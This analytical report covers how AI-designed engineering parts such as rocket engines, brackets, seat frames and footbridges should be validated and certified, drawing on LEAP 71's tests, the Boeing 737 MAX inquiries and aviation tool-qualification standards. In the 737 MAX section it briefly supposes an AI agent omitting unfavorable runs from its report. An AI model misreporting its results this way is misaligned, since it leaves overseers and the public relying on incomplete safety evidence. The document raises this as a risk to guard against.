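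### LEAP 71's rocket engines

LEAP 71, a company in Dubai, designs rocket engines with a program called Noyron. An engineer enters basic requirements such as the propellant and the thrust, and Noyron generates a complete engine design ready for 3D printing. Noyron is a borderline case of AI design. The press often describes its engines as AI-designed, but co-founder Lin Kayser told 3D ADEPT Media (2026) that it works from physics and fixed rules and, unlike a chatbot, always gives the same output for the same input.

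The company first fired one of these engines on June 14, 2024, at a commercial test site in England. The engine burned kerosene and liquid oxygen and was designed for 5 kilonewtons of thrust. TCT Magazine's *Behind the scenes at world first hot fire test* (2024) reports that the cooling channels were 0.8 millimeters wide at their narrowest, and that nobody had scanned the engine to check that they were clear of metal powder. When engineers cleaned it in an ultrasonic bath, specks of metal came out.

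Before lighting the engine, the engineers blew nitrogen through it. They wanted a flow of 0.67 kilograms per second but got 0.583, about 13 percent less, even with the valve fully open. The engine was losing much more pressure than Noyron had predicted. They mainly suspected that the printed channel walls were rougher than expected. A second test reached 0.654 kilograms per second, perhaps because the first had blown out some debris.

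The engine then fired for 3.5 seconds and again for 12, and a later inspection found no damage. At least two of the predictions behind the design still needed correcting. LEAP 71 said it would change the cooling channels that Noyron generates. According to TCT Magazine, the company also updated Noyron's thermal models because the engine had stayed cooler than expected, at around 140°C.

The company later tested two methane-burning engines, each designed for 20 kilonewtons of thrust. One had a conventional bell-shaped nozzle and ran steadily at its intended pressure and thrust. The other was an aerospike, in which the exhaust flows along the outside of a central spike. It reached full pressure, but startup problems limited it to a single burn (TCT Magazine, *LEAP 71 successfully tests two different 20kN methalox rocket engines*). In a statement carried by Zawya, Kayser said that startup, shutdown,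 sealing and material fatigue "demand practical testing", particularly in an engine's pumps and turbines.

A much larger aerospike, with 200 kilonewtons of thrust, was ready for testing by March 2026. Aspire Space (2026) wants to use it in a reusable spacecraft and planned to fire it for the first time later that year, but there appears to be no public report of a firing by early December.

The test site's staff only had to decide that a firing was safe, and nobody had to certify the engines for flight. Most of those present watched by camera from a neighboring test stand, so an explosion would probably have hurt nobody, though it would have destroyed the engine.

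Kayser argues that Noyron's consistency will make certification easier, because engineers can trace every dimension back to a rule in the code. This would help them find the cause of a mistake and correct it in later designs. But a consistent system can still be inaccurate, and Noyron would have repeated its wrong prediction of the pressure loss every time until somebody measured the actual loss.

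### Optimized parts in aircraft and cars

Some optimized parts have reached the market. Airbus used topology optimization to design ribs for the front edge of the A380's wing, as Krog, Tucker and Rollema described in 2002. Further rounds of optimization then set the ribs' detailed shape and thickness. BMW's i8 Roadster, on sale from 2018, had a 3D-printed, topology-optimized bracket in its folding roof.

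Airbus also tested a complete A380 airframe. In February 2006 the wing broke at about 1.45 times its limit load, just short of the required 1.5, so Airbus strengthened it before the aircraft entered service. The test shows that an experienced manufacturer can narrowly miss a strength requirement even on a wing it has analyzed thoroughly. The break was between the engines and is not evidence against the optimized ribs.

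Neither the A380 ribs nor the car roof bracket is good evidence for approving parts by simulation alone. The ribs belonged to an aircraft that went through extensive physical tests, and a roof bracket carries much less risk than a wing.

### How publicity distorts the record

Most public accounts of these projects come from their developers, and press coverage tends to broaden the claims. Dezeen's *NASA uses AI to design hardware that is "three times better in performance"* also reports that the components save two-thirds of the weight. Results for the EXCITE bracket support figures like these, but only for some comparisons.

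The milled bracket has a slightly higher frequency than the engineers' first version at a third of the mass. McClelland calculates the threefold improvement by dividing frequency by mass and comparing the result with version 3, which missed both the frequency requirement and the mass target. The milled bracket is only about 20 percent better than version 4 on this measure, and slightly heavier. McClelland had a good reason to leave out version 4, since it could not be manufactured. But the comparison still covers only one bracket and two engineers working for two days. McClelland reports similar gains on 20 other applications without comparing them in the same detail.

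The claims about LEAP 71 have similar problems. The University of Sheffield, which helped test the first engine, wrote that Noyron designed it "autonomously without human intervention". According to the same announcement, the university's team gave practical feedback while LEAP 71 developed the code. In 2026 Kayser said the first engine "performed perfectly" and every later one worked. This is fair if "worked" means the engine ignited and produced thrust, but it leaves out the unexpected pressure loss and the aerospike's startup problems.

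Failures that end a project are less likely to be published. Kayser says LEAP 71 has tested a new engine every four weeks, which would be about 20 in 18 months, but detailed public accounts cover only a few. The published cases therefore cannot show how often AI-designed objects fail their first test.

### Chips and drugs

The chip industry has data on how often chips built on the basis of computer checks fail, although the data cover chips in general, not only those designed with AI. A set of the masks used to print an advanced chip can cost millions of dollars, so designers cannot afford to build one prototype after another. Before sending a design to be manufactured, they simulate the circuit and use formal verification, which proves mathematically that parts of it behave as specified for every permitted input.

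Wilson Research Group and Siemens regularly survey chip design teams about "first-silicon success", meaning that the first manufactured version is good enough for production. In their 2024 survey, only 14 percent of projects achieved this, down from 24 percent in 2022. Success was this rare even though digital circuits follow exact logical rules, which should make them easier to check than a metal part with hidden flaws.

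This rate does not measure how often faulty chips reach customers, because many first versions mostly work and engineers test them before selling any. Computer checks are enough to justify the cost of making the first chips, but companies still need physical tests before they sell them.

Drugs are at the other extreme, because no simulation can reliably predict how a new molecule will affect a large and varied group of patients. Regulators therefore require human trials however the developer found the drug, although AI may shorten the search. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug it found with AI to treat lung scarring. Phase 3 is normally the last and largest stage of trials before approval. According to the company's announcement, the lead investigator expected approval to take another three to four years if things went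 well.

### What the cases have in common

In the engineering cases with detailed test results, some predictions were good and others needed correcting:

| Object | What the tests confirmed | What manufacture or testing corrected |
|---|---|---|
| ST5 antenna | Signal strength and reflected power | Branching shapes were too hard to build precisely |
| EXCITE bracket | Vibration frequency | Failure load, and which version was strongest |
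| First LEAP 71 engine | Steady running without damage | Pressure loss and temperature |
| LEAP 71's 20 kN aerospike | Full chamber pressure | Startup |

Many of the corrections concern differences between the designed shape and the manufactured object. Rough channel walls and uncertain metal strength would affect a conventional part too, but they matter more for the thin, intricate shapes that optimizers often produce. A finer mesh would not have revealed either problem. As in the fracture challenges, the model predicted the bracket's elastic behavior well but its failure badly.

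None of these cases shows an AI-designed object going into demanding use on simulation alone, and there appears to be no well-documented example elsewhere. Companies may well sell simple optimized parts, such as minor brackets, without testing each design, but they rarely publish how they approve them. Even if such parts have an excellent record, outsiders cannot use it as evidence unless the results are published.

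## What evidence an AI-proposed design should need before use

A company that wants to use an AI-designed object without testing it has to decide whether the object needs more evidence than a human-designed one. The engineers who built the evolved antenna, the EXCITE bracket and the first LEAP 71 engine never had to decide this, because they tested each object. One view is that an object should meet the same requirements whoever designed it. The other is that its origin matters, because present rules rely on the designer's experience and on resemblance to earlier designs.

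### The case for the same rules

A bracket breaks at the same load whether an engineer or an optimizer designed it, and European aviation law largely follows the same reasoning. Under EASA's *21.B.70 Certification specifications*, the agency adds "special conditions" to its normal rules if a product has novel or unusual features, if its intended use is unconventional, or if experience with similar products has revealed a danger. These grounds all depend on the product and its use, not on who or what designed it.

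The FAA's roadmap for AI safety similarly advises using existing aviation safety requirements. In slides about the roadmap, the FAA (2024) calls AI "an engineering tool, not an intelligent being". This is only indirect support, because the roadmap covers AI in aircraft and their operation, not parts that AI designed.

A rule requiring extra tests only for AI designs would also be hard to enforce. Many engineers already use optimization software, so it is hard to say where AI design begins. A company could have an engineer make small changes to an optimizer's bracket and submit it as human work.

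### The case that origin matters

Written requirements are incomplete, and experienced designers fill many of the gaps by habit, such as by leaving room for a wrench and avoiding pockets that trap water. An optimizer does neither unless someone adds the requirement. One optimizer produced a lens more than 20 meters thick because nobody had specified a limit on thickness.

How a company found a design is also evidence about the error in its predicted strength. Suppose two companies, using equally accurate models, each submit a bracket with a predicted strength of 40 kilonewtons. One company analyzed a single design and the other picked the best of 1,000, a difference the drawings would not show. If regulators know nothing else about the designs, they should expect the second bracket to be weaker because of selection bias.

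EASA already considers a company's record when it decides how much of the company's work to check. It rates whether each part of the project is novel, whether it is complex, and how well the company has performed before. For a part whose failure could be catastrophic, the ratings give these risk classes:

| Company's record | Neither novel nor complex | Novel or complex | Novel and complex |
|---|---|---|---|
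| High | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Medium | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Low or unknown | 3 | 4 | 4 |

In class 1, EASA checks nothing itself. In class 4, it reviews a large amount of data, examines the test results in detail and takes part in many of the tests and audits. Replacing tests with simulation counts as novel, and a change of software can too. In its guidance on structures, EASA (2024) also counts additive manufacturing and layouts outside the company's previous experience as novel, and structures with several interacting failure modes as complex. The lattice bracket would therefore be in class 3 even if an excellent company submitted it, and in class 4 if a newcomer did. Both companies would have to meet the same strength requirement.

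### What EASA's draft memorandum supports

In Section 7 of CM-S-014, its draft memorandum on simulation, which covers extrapolation and similarity, EASA compares a new design with an approved one in its features, behavior, design conditions, methods and assumptions, regardless of who or what designed it. An unfamiliar shape would therefore need more testing under this section whether it came from an optimizer or a human.

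Section 8, which covers experience, seems to favor the other position, but its expectations apply to the people who run the simulation. EASA expects companies to set the qualifications analysts need, based on education, years of experience and previous projects, and to have rules for peer review and for passing on lessons learned. A company that cannot convince EASA that it can do the analysis may have to hire a more experienced company. Experienced analysts could meet all these expectations while assessing a shape that came from an optimizer.

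The criteria fit badly when the analyst is an AI agent. Experience is valuable mainly because engineers find out how their predictions turned out, but an agent may complete thousands of analyses in a week without learning whether any of the parts held. The nearest equivalent to experience would be a record of the agent's predictions for similar objects, filed before the tests and including those that were wrong. A qualified person would still need to understand the analysis well enough to reject it.

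Neither section asks how many designs the company compared before choosing one. This is the main gap for optimized parts.

The same-rules position is therefore right that AI-proposed designs should meet the same requirements as other designs, but the other position is right that they need different evidence. A company should have to disclose how many candidates it compared, what model scored them, and whether the people or programs that checked the chosen design relied on that model or its data. These disclosures are just as relevant when a human team uses an optimizer, so regulators would not need to define AI design.

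### A procedure in eight steps

The procedure below is an inference from practices in several industries, not existing law. Each step has a precedent, but no regulator appears to require the whole sequence for AI-designed objects.

1. *State the context of use.* The company writes down what the model must predict, under which loads, and what other evidence will support the decision. It adds the facts about the search listed above.

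2. *Rate the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision.* NASA's matrix or V&V 40 would serve. A European aerospace standard, *Verification and validation of numerical models and simulations*, also sets its recommendations by level of criticality.

3. *Locate the design against the validation domain.* The company does this separately for each prediction, as with the lattice bracket. Padfield and colleagues combine similar judgments for helicopter simulation.

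4. *Correct the predicted margin for selection.* If the margin disappears, the company strengthens the design or chooses another.

5. *Have an independent party repeat the analysis with another solver.* This party starts from the original requirements, not the designer's input files. EASA's *21.A.231 Scope* already requires design organizations to have an independent function that verifies their evidence of compliance, and to account for work by partners and subcontractors. Using a second solver goes further. If the two results disagree by more than an agreed amount, the company has to find out why instead of averaging them.

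6. *Test what remains extrapolated.* The company files its predictions and its limits for an acceptable match beforehand. A miss counts against the model even if the part survives.

7. *Check the made part against the model.* Measuring the shape is not enough for a printed part. EASA warns that its properties can depend on its orientation in the printer and on the temporary supports that hold it up. The company therefore needs test samples that it printed under the same conditions.

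8. *Release in stages and monitor.* The company starts with a few units where failure would do little harm, and decides in advance what finding would stop the release. It also records every fault in the model. NASA added a requirement to track such faults to its simulation standard in 2024.

Simulation alone is enough if the company can skip step 6. If the object's failure could injure someone, the company can skip that step only when no important prediction is an extrapolation and the margin after steps 4 and 5 is clearly larger than the errors in earlier tests. If a failure would only cost money, the company can reasonably accept some extrapolation. The three cases below use invented numbers.

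### A bracket for a camera drone

A company makes drones that photograph crops over empty fields. An optimizer compares 1,000 designs for a printed nylon bracket that holds a 0.6-kilogram camera, and the company picks the strongest. In a hard landing, the camera pulls on the bracket with about 60 newtons, so with a safety factor of 1.5 the bracket must hold 90 newtons.

The model predicts a strength of 180 newtons for the bracket. Its errors are typically 5 percent, so its prediction for the best of 1,000 designs could be about 16 percent too high, which would put the strength at 155 newtons. A consultant using another solver gets 150. The company uses the lower figure, which gives a margin of 150/90 − 1, or 0.67. The real strength would have to be 40 percent below 150 newtons before the bracket fell short of the required 90.

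The company has already broken 20 brackets of the same nylon from the same printer, with similar shapes and thicknesses, and the model never overpredicted their strength by more than 12 percent. Similar brackets have also flown for hundreds of hours at the same stresses without cracking. Simulation alone is enough in this case, but the company should still weigh and measure the first few brackets, and fit them to ten drones before fitting them to all.

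The company would need more evidence if the drone flew over people, because a camera that fell from 60 meters could hit someone at about 120 kilometers per hour. Although the bracket would be no weaker, the company should then test several copies until they break, which would cost very little. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Recommended Guidance for Certification of AM Components* (2025) likewise classifies printed aircraft parts by the consequences of their failure.

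### A car seat frame

An AI agent designs the back frame of a car's front seat as a branching aluminum casting. The shoulder belt attaches to the top of the frame, so if the frame tears in a crash, the belt may no longer hold the occupant. The frame must withstand a pull of 20 kilonewtons, including a factor of safety.

The agent compared 200 frames, and the best has a predicted strength of 32 kilonewtons. In tests of 15 earlier frames, the model's predictions were typically off by 8 percent. Choosing the best of 200 predictions could therefore overstate the strength by about 22 percent, which would leave 26 kilonewtons and a margin of 0.31. An independent team using another solver calculates a strength of 27 kilonewtons.

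The figure of 8 percent may, however, be far too low for this frame, and the selection correction does not account for this. The earlier frames were stamped from sheet steel and bent before they broke, whereas the casting could tear suddenly at a junction. Thin junctions can also contain small pores that weaken the metal. Both solvers used strength data from thick, separately cast bars, so their agreement is weak evidence about the strength of the junctions.

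The design needs physical tests as well as simulation. The company should cut junctions from real castings, record its predictions, and then pull the junctions apart. It should then crash-test complete seats on a sled and load at least one frame until it breaks, to check the predicted strength.

The answer could change if the company had already broken frames with the same casting process and the same kind of junction, and the model had predicted the failure loads well. It could then treat the new frame as a modified version, much as aircraft seat makers do. (The law could still require a physical test.)

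### A footbridge

A city wants a steel footbridge with a 30-meter span. An optimizer tries 50,000 layouts and selects the lightest, which uses 80 standard steel tubes. The builder will weld the tubes with joints that the design code covers, in sizes for which engineers have tested the code's strength formulas.

Selection bias is a smaller problem here because all 50,000 layouts rely on the same formulas and share much of their error. The larger worry is that the optimizer loads dozens of tubes to their limits at once. The engineers therefore allow no tube or joint to carry more than 85 percent of what the code permits, and rerun the optimizer with this limit.

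An independent engineer models the bridge in another program and checks every joint and every stage of construction. The forces from the two programs agree within 3 percent. The engineer also removes the tubes from the model one at a time, and the bridge still carries its own weight and a small crowd in every case.

Simulation and the code's formulas are enough to approve the bridge's strength. Although a collapse could kill more people than a broken seat frame, the bridge needs less new testing because engineers have tested its kinds of tubes and joints many times, while nobody has tested anything like the seat frame's casting.

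Before the bridge opens, the builder places water tanks on the deck and measures how far it sags. The model predicts 12 millimeters, and the city has agreed to keep the bridge closed if the deck sags more than 14. The test can reveal a missing weld or a wrong support, though it does not measure the bridge's strength. Agreeing on a limit beforehand makes it harder to explain away a large deflection, as engineers in Hartford did when they measured twice the predicted one.

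If the optimizer had also shaped the joints, simulation alone would not be enough, and the builder would have to test several copies of the most heavily loaded joints to failure before using the design.

### If AI produces thousands of designs

A company needs to complete the eight steps only for designs it means to use. It can discard others based on a rough model, which answers the objection that eight steps per design are far too slow. JetZero, a US company developing an aircraft whose wings blend into its body, has used AI agents to explore different shapes. "We're running a million conceptual designs," its chief executive, Tom O'Leary, said in an article by Graham Warwick reprinted in JDA Aviation Technology Solutions' *BWB and AI*, but JetZero will build very few of them.

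The objection is stronger for a company that sells thousands of different designs, such as brackets tailored to each customer's machine. It could ask for approval of a bounded design family instead of each design. For printed lattice brackets, the application might fix the alloy, the printer settings and the maximum load, and limit the thickness of the struts. It should also limit the physical behavior, for example by requiring every strut to have a λ below 0.7, so that the struts should yield before they buckle. A program would then reject any design outside the limits.

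EASA has a partial precedent for this. It reduces its checks when a company reuses a well-proven item in essentially the same way, and does none when the item is identical. A design family extends this approach from identical items to similar ones, so the company has to show that the designs in between also work.

The company could begin by testing the extremes. If three dimensions can vary, their highest and lowest values give eight combinations, and the company can break a bracket for each. The number of combinations doubles with each added dimension, so a design family needs tight limits on all but a few dimensions. Testing the extremes is especially important because optimizers often push designs to the edge of the permitted range.

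The company could then test a random sample of the designs it sells. If all 59 brackets in a sample reach the required strength, the company can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of the family are too weak, by the same arithmetic as for the 299 coupons. An outsider should draw the sample so that the company cannot choose its best designs.

Allowing 5 percent of designs to be weak would be good enough for a camera bracket but not for a part that keeps someone alive. In a family of 2,000 designs, that is 100 weak ones. For critical parts, the company could also pull every finished part to its limit load before shipping it, similar to NASA's protoflight tests. This takes minutes per part and catches the weakest ones.

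The approval should lapse if the company changes the alloy or the printer, or retrains the model that generates the designs. If a sampled part fails, the approval should be suspended until the company knows why.

### Failures that nobody has foreseen

The opposite objection is that the procedure is too weak, because step 3 can only list failures that someone has thought of. If nobody realizes that metal powder trapped inside a hollow strut might cause corrosion, the table will not list corrosion as an extrapolation, and nobody will test for it.

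Tests to failure provide part of the evidence a new design needs. A complete bracket will break at its weakest point under the applied load, even if nobody predicted it would break there. This is a good reason to test at least one complete object of a new kind, in addition to its separate pieces. But a short test cannot reveal damage that takes years to develop.

Releasing a design in stages can reveal some slow damage. *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports that the FAA plans to gain experience with AI in experimental aircraft and small drones before relying on it in scheduled passenger flights. The same order makes sense for AI-designed parts. Suppose 200 drones with an AI-designed bracket each fly 500 hours and no bracket breaks. If the risk of a break per hour is constant, the company can be 95 percent confident that this risk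 is below 3 in 100,000. However, these flights provide almost no evidence about cracks that start after 500 hours.

Monitoring is also much less useful for rare loads. Most car seats never go through a severe crash, and a footbridge may not carry its largest crowd for decades. Thousands of seats could be on the road for years before anyone learned that the frame tears. Protecting such objects against unforeseen failures has to depend mostly on tests to destruction, generous margins, and spare load paths that limit the harm if one part breaks. A light, optimized casting may have small margins and few spare load paths, which strengthens the case for testing it.

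## Who should certify an AI-proposed design

The eight steps in the previous section produce evidence, but somebody still has to decide whether it is good enough and answer for that decision if the object fails. Existing arrangements divide these jobs differently:

| Arrangement | Who produces the evidence | Who checks it before use | Who answers for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type certificate (airliners) | Manufacturer | The manufacturer's own checkers and the aviation authority | Manufacturer, which can lose its approvals |
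| Self-certification (US cars, most machinery in the EU) | Manufacturer | Usually nobody outside the company | Manufacturer, through recalls, fines and lawsuits |
| Engineer's seal (US buildings and bridges) | Engineer of record and staff | City or state, plus an independent reviewer for unusual designs | The engineer, who can lose their license, and the firm |

A type certificate approves an aircraft's design. No authority has enough staff to check every calculation behind one, so Europe and the United States rely heavily on the manufacturer's employees. In Europe, EASA first approves the company as a design organization. Some of the company's engineers prepare the evidence, others check it, and the company declares in its own name that the design complies. EASA then examines the parts it considers risky. In the United States, the FAA delegates some of its powers to a unit inside the company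 through Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The law firm Adams and Reese explains in *Organization Designation Authorization* that the company pays the unit's members, but they answer to the FAA for this work.

Self-certification works best when the government can buy the finished product and test it, as US regulators do with cars. It is a weaker safeguard when the object is one of a kind or when a flaw could take years to appear. A licensed engineer's seal makes a named person, the engineer of record, responsible for a design before anyone builds it.

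### How delegation failed on the Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. In both cases a sensor gave a false reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A new software function called MCAS, which relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors, then pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. AI did not design MCAS, and the failure was not structural, but official inquiries into the crashes examined in detail how delegated checking had missed the danger.

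The Joint Authorities Technical Review brought together specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the team took the view that even extensive delegation could be safe if the FAA stayed closely involved. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had too few specialists, and some of its engineers had little experience with key parts of the aircraft.

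The design also changed while the FAA was certifying it. Boeing first developed MCAS for certain high-speed turns, then modified it for low speeds and made it much more aggressive. Boeing did not update all the certification documents to match. It also reused data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft without enough checks that they still applied, which is the same mistake as using a model outside its validation domain.

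*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes four cases in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA failed to represent the FAA's interests. In 2013, one such employee agreed to a plan not to emphasize that MCAS was a new function. Boeing feared that calling it new would raise costs and lead to more certification work and pilot training. The staff found no evidence that the employee told the FAA about the plan. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the employees in this role who responded said they perceived "undue pressure".

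Boeing also had an unfavorable test result that it did not share. A company test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, although federal guidelines assume pilots will respond within four seconds. According to the committee's staff, Boeing had no duty to give the FAA this result. A company might likewise have no duty to disclose unfavorable runs that its AI agent left out of a report.

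The US Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, so the process itself was inadequate. Taking all the certification work back from Boeing might not have been enough, since the House committee's staff documented cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists.

### What changed after the crashes

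Congress reformed the system in December 2020, and the FAA can no longer let a company approve the people who act on the agency's behalf. *Title 49—Transportation* of the U.S. Code also makes it illegal for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with their work, and each violation can bring a civil penalty. Interference includes harassment, threats, and assigning them duties that conflict with their FAA work. Federal regulations in the eCFR separately make the company responsible for preventing interference. The threat of a personal penalty should make supervisors more careful, but the law still requires employees to report interference to an office of the same company, which investigates and then informs the FAA.

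Besides changing delegation, the reforms require manufacturers to adopt formal systems for managing safety risks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. The inspector general made 14 recommendations in 2021, and a federal website still lists two as open. One is for the FAA to update its rule on changed aircraft so that it covers new technology in old designs.

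The FAA has also returned some powers to Boeing. In 2025 it extended the company's delegated authority for three years (AVweb, *FAA Extends Boeing’s Delegated Inspection Program Amid Safety Improvements*). In July 2026 it allowed Boeing to issue airworthiness certificates for all its new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. These certificates cover individual finished aircraft, not designs. The FAA and Boeing had alternated weeks on the final checks since September 2025, and their findings were similar (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

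Regulators could use such comparisons before trusting an AI checker. An even better test would have the AI and human inspectors check the same objects, including some with known faults, because agreement on sound objects shows little about whether either would notice a dangerous one.

### When a tool itself needs approval

Aviation software engineers have long had to decide how far to trust their tools. Their main standard for this is DO-330, published in Europe as ED-215. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the FAA recognizes it as part of an acceptable way to show compliance.

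The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) explains that a tool needs qualification if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. Qualification means providing evidence that engineers can rely on the tool for a particular project. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, usually doesn't need qualification because engineers test the finished software. A program that writes source code from diagrams does need it if nobody compares the code with the diagrams.

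DO-330 has five levels of rigor, from the strictest, TQL-1, with 76 objectives, to the lightest, TQL-5, with 14. At TQL-5, nobody has to examine how the developers built the tool. A table by the software company Rapita Systems shows that the level depends on how dangerous a software failure would be and on what the tool could do wrong. Car engineers use a similar principle in ISO 26262, their standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems. They ask whether a faulty tool could introduce an error or miss one, and how likely they would be to notice. If they would almost certainly notice, the tool needs no qualification.

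DO-330 does not apply to a tool that designs brackets, but AdaCore, another software company, points out that any field can adopt the standard by defining its own criteria. If regulators applied the aviation levels to a part whose failure would be catastrophic, the result might look like this:

| How the company uses the AI tool | What a fault in the tool could do | Level |
|---|---|---|
| It proposes a bracket, and others verify every requirement | Waste time | None needed |
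| It proposes a bracket, and nobody verifies some requirements | Put an error into the part | TQL-1 |
| It replaces one check, and the company drops other checks because of its result | Miss an error | TQL-4 |
| It replaces one check and nothing else | Miss an error | TQL-5 |

A large learned model would be hard to qualify at TQL-1, which requires evidence about how the developers specified, built and tested the tool. The Forum for Aeronautical Software adds that, at TQL-4 and stricter levels, the tools used to build the tool also need qualification if nobody verifies their output, which for an AI model could include the software that trained it. The company would also have to reconsider the evidence whenever the supplier updated the model. Verifying the bracket is therefore usually more practical than qualifying the AI that proposed it.

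Verifying a bracket is harder than verifying code, because a reviewer can compare source code with diagrams line by line but cannot tell from a drawing how strong an unfamiliar shape is. Unless the shape lies within the simulation model's validation domain, somebody has to test it physically, and a second AI system trained on the same solver results cannot replace that test.

TQL-5 also seems too lenient for an AI system that replaces the last check on a critical part, because black-box tests show little about how a learned model handles unfamiliar cases. Regulators would do better to require a measured record of the faults the system catches and misses in similar parts.

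### Sealing AI-assisted work

The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has considered whether engineers may seal work that AI helped to produce. It listed the case, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, among its new ethics rulings in the September 2025 issue of *PE Matters*. In the case, an engineer uses AI to draft both a groundwater pollution report and plans for changing the water infrastructure at the same site. The engineer checks the report thoroughly but only skims the plans. The client then finds that the plans have misaligned dimensions and lack safety features required by local rules.

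NSPE's ethics board found that the engineer had acted unethically by sealing the plans without keeping "responsible charge" of the work. NSPE defines this as active involvement from conception to completion, with the licensed engineer or people under that engineer's supervision making the engineering decisions. Reviewing finished drawings without having taken part in the design is not enough. The board did not object to the use of AI as such.

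Read strictly, this definition would prevent an engineer from sealing a finished AI design even after checking it carefully. The board's comparison with an intern suggests a workable reading, in which the engineer sets guidelines and constraints, challenges the proposals, and accepts one only after understanding it. For an optimized bracket, the engineer would choose the loads, limit the shapes the optimizer may try, and decide how to check the selected design, but would not have to follow all 1,000 candidates.

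The board found no general duty to tell the client about AI use unless the contract requires it, but recommended considering disclosure when AI plays a significant role. That recommendation is too weak for an optimized part, because a reviewer needs to know the size of the search to correct for selection bias.

Other statements also leave the responsibility with people. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors has advised that AI software is a tool and that the board's rules do not directly ban it. NSPE's *Position Statement No. 03-1774—Artificial Intelligence* (2023) says that people who design, develop or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. This would extend professional duties to some AI developers, few of whom need an engineering license today.

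### What the EU's new liability rules change

A seal or certificate does not determine who pays if the object injures someone. The European Union's new product liability directive, 2024/2853, covers products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. As under the old rules, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

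The directive now explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. It also covers digital manufacturing files, which contain the instructions a machine needs to make an object. A company that sells a defective file for a 3D-printed bracket could be liable even if the customer prints the part. A printed joint inside a building can also be a product under the directive, although the building itself is not.

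A manufacturer that sells a bracket remains liable for a defective design even if an AI system proposed it. The AI tool's supplier may also be liable, but this is less clear. Someone injured by the bracket would have to show that a defect in the tool caused the injury, which could be difficult if the manufacturer chose the wrong loads or ignored the tool's limits.

The rules on evidence may affect engineers more. If the injured person has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume the product was defective if the company fails to disclose it. Companies therefore have a good reason to keep complete logs of their optimizer and simulation runs. In most EU countries, a manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A manufacturer could hardly use this defense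 if testing one bracket to failure would have revealed the weakness.

### Four candidates

The engineer of record is usually the best person to take primary responsibility, because they know what the object is for, set its requirements and can refuse to release it. But they often work for the company that wants the approval, and may not know the AI tool's weaknesses.

*The AI tool's supplier* knows the tool best but usually doesn't know which alloy and printing process the customer will use or what loads the part will carry. The supplier should therefore answer for its claims about the tool, such as the range of designs it tested the tool on and the tool's known faults. Many suppliers of aviation software tools already sell qualification packages of this kind, but their customers still have to show that the package fits their own use.

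*An independent body* can repeat the analysis without having a stake in the design, but it is less independent if the company can choose a lenient reviewer or push down the price. Before the Miami footbridge collapsed, the outside reviewer of its design had cut both the fee and the time for the work. Los Angeles reduces this problem for tall buildings by requiring developers to choose from reviewers it recommends.

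*The regulator* can refuse approval and can learn from failures across many companies. But the 737 MAX inquiries show that it can lack specialists and give in to industry pressure. It should concentrate on designs that are both unfamiliar and dangerous, and keep enough specialists to question the work it delegates.

No single party should certify every AI-proposed design. For the camera bracket in the previous section, a competent company engineer could approve the design alone, because a failure would only cost money. The footbridge needs an engineer's seal and an independent check of every joint. For the car seat frame, the carmaker should remain responsible, but an outside laboratory should receive the predictions before it breaks the frames in testing. An equally novel airliner part would also need the regulator's direct attention.

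### Could an AI system certify?

Certification combines finding errors with bearing responsibility, and an AI system may be able to do only the first. An independent laboratory could measure how well it finds errors by planting known faults in a set of designs and giving the same set to the AI system and to experienced engineers. If the AI system found more of the faults without raising many more false alarms, leaving it out of the process would be wrong.

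Bearing responsibility means being able to lose a license, pay damages or face punishment, none of which an AI system can meaningfully do. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that US law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to a "qualified private person". An AI system is not a legal person. NSPE's definition of responsible charge also reserves engineering decisions for people.

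The best argument for letting AI certify designs is that the human signature could become a formality. If the AI system is right far more often than the engineer, the engineer will learn to sign whatever it approves, and may then take the blame for errors that nobody could expect a person to catch. The company that uses the AI system could instead bear the responsibility, without a named engineer.

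That could work for the camera bracket, where money can compensate for most of the harm. It is a poor arrangement for the seat frame, because compensation does not undo a death and a small company may go bankrupt before paying it. A named engineer also has a personal reason to stop a doubtful release. But the engineer needs enough time, access to the evidence and protection from pressure, which some of Boeing's representatives appear to have lacked.

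A company can rerun an AI checker until it approves a design, so the check can be compromised even though the checker has no job to lose. Suppose a checker wrongly passes a dangerous design 10 percent of the time, and each run is independent. After ten runs, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. An outside party should therefore fix the checker's version and instructions in advance, run it, and keep every result.

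### When designs multiply

An engineer who works 1,700 hours a year and seals 50 designs can spend 34 hours on each. If AI tools raise the number of designs to 1,000, the engineer has 1.7 hours for each. That is hardly enough to understand an unfamiliar structure, let alone to take part in its design from the beginning.

When designs arrive faster than reviewers can check them, regulators should issue fewer approvals rather than make each review less thorough. They could charge companies the full cost of reviewing each design, which would discourage them from submitting hundreds of marginal variants. They could also approve a bounded design family, as the previous section proposed. The program that enforces the family's limits would itself need qualification, since nobody would check its individual decisions. This is feasible because a short program with fixed rules is much easier to examine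 than the AI system that generates the brackets.

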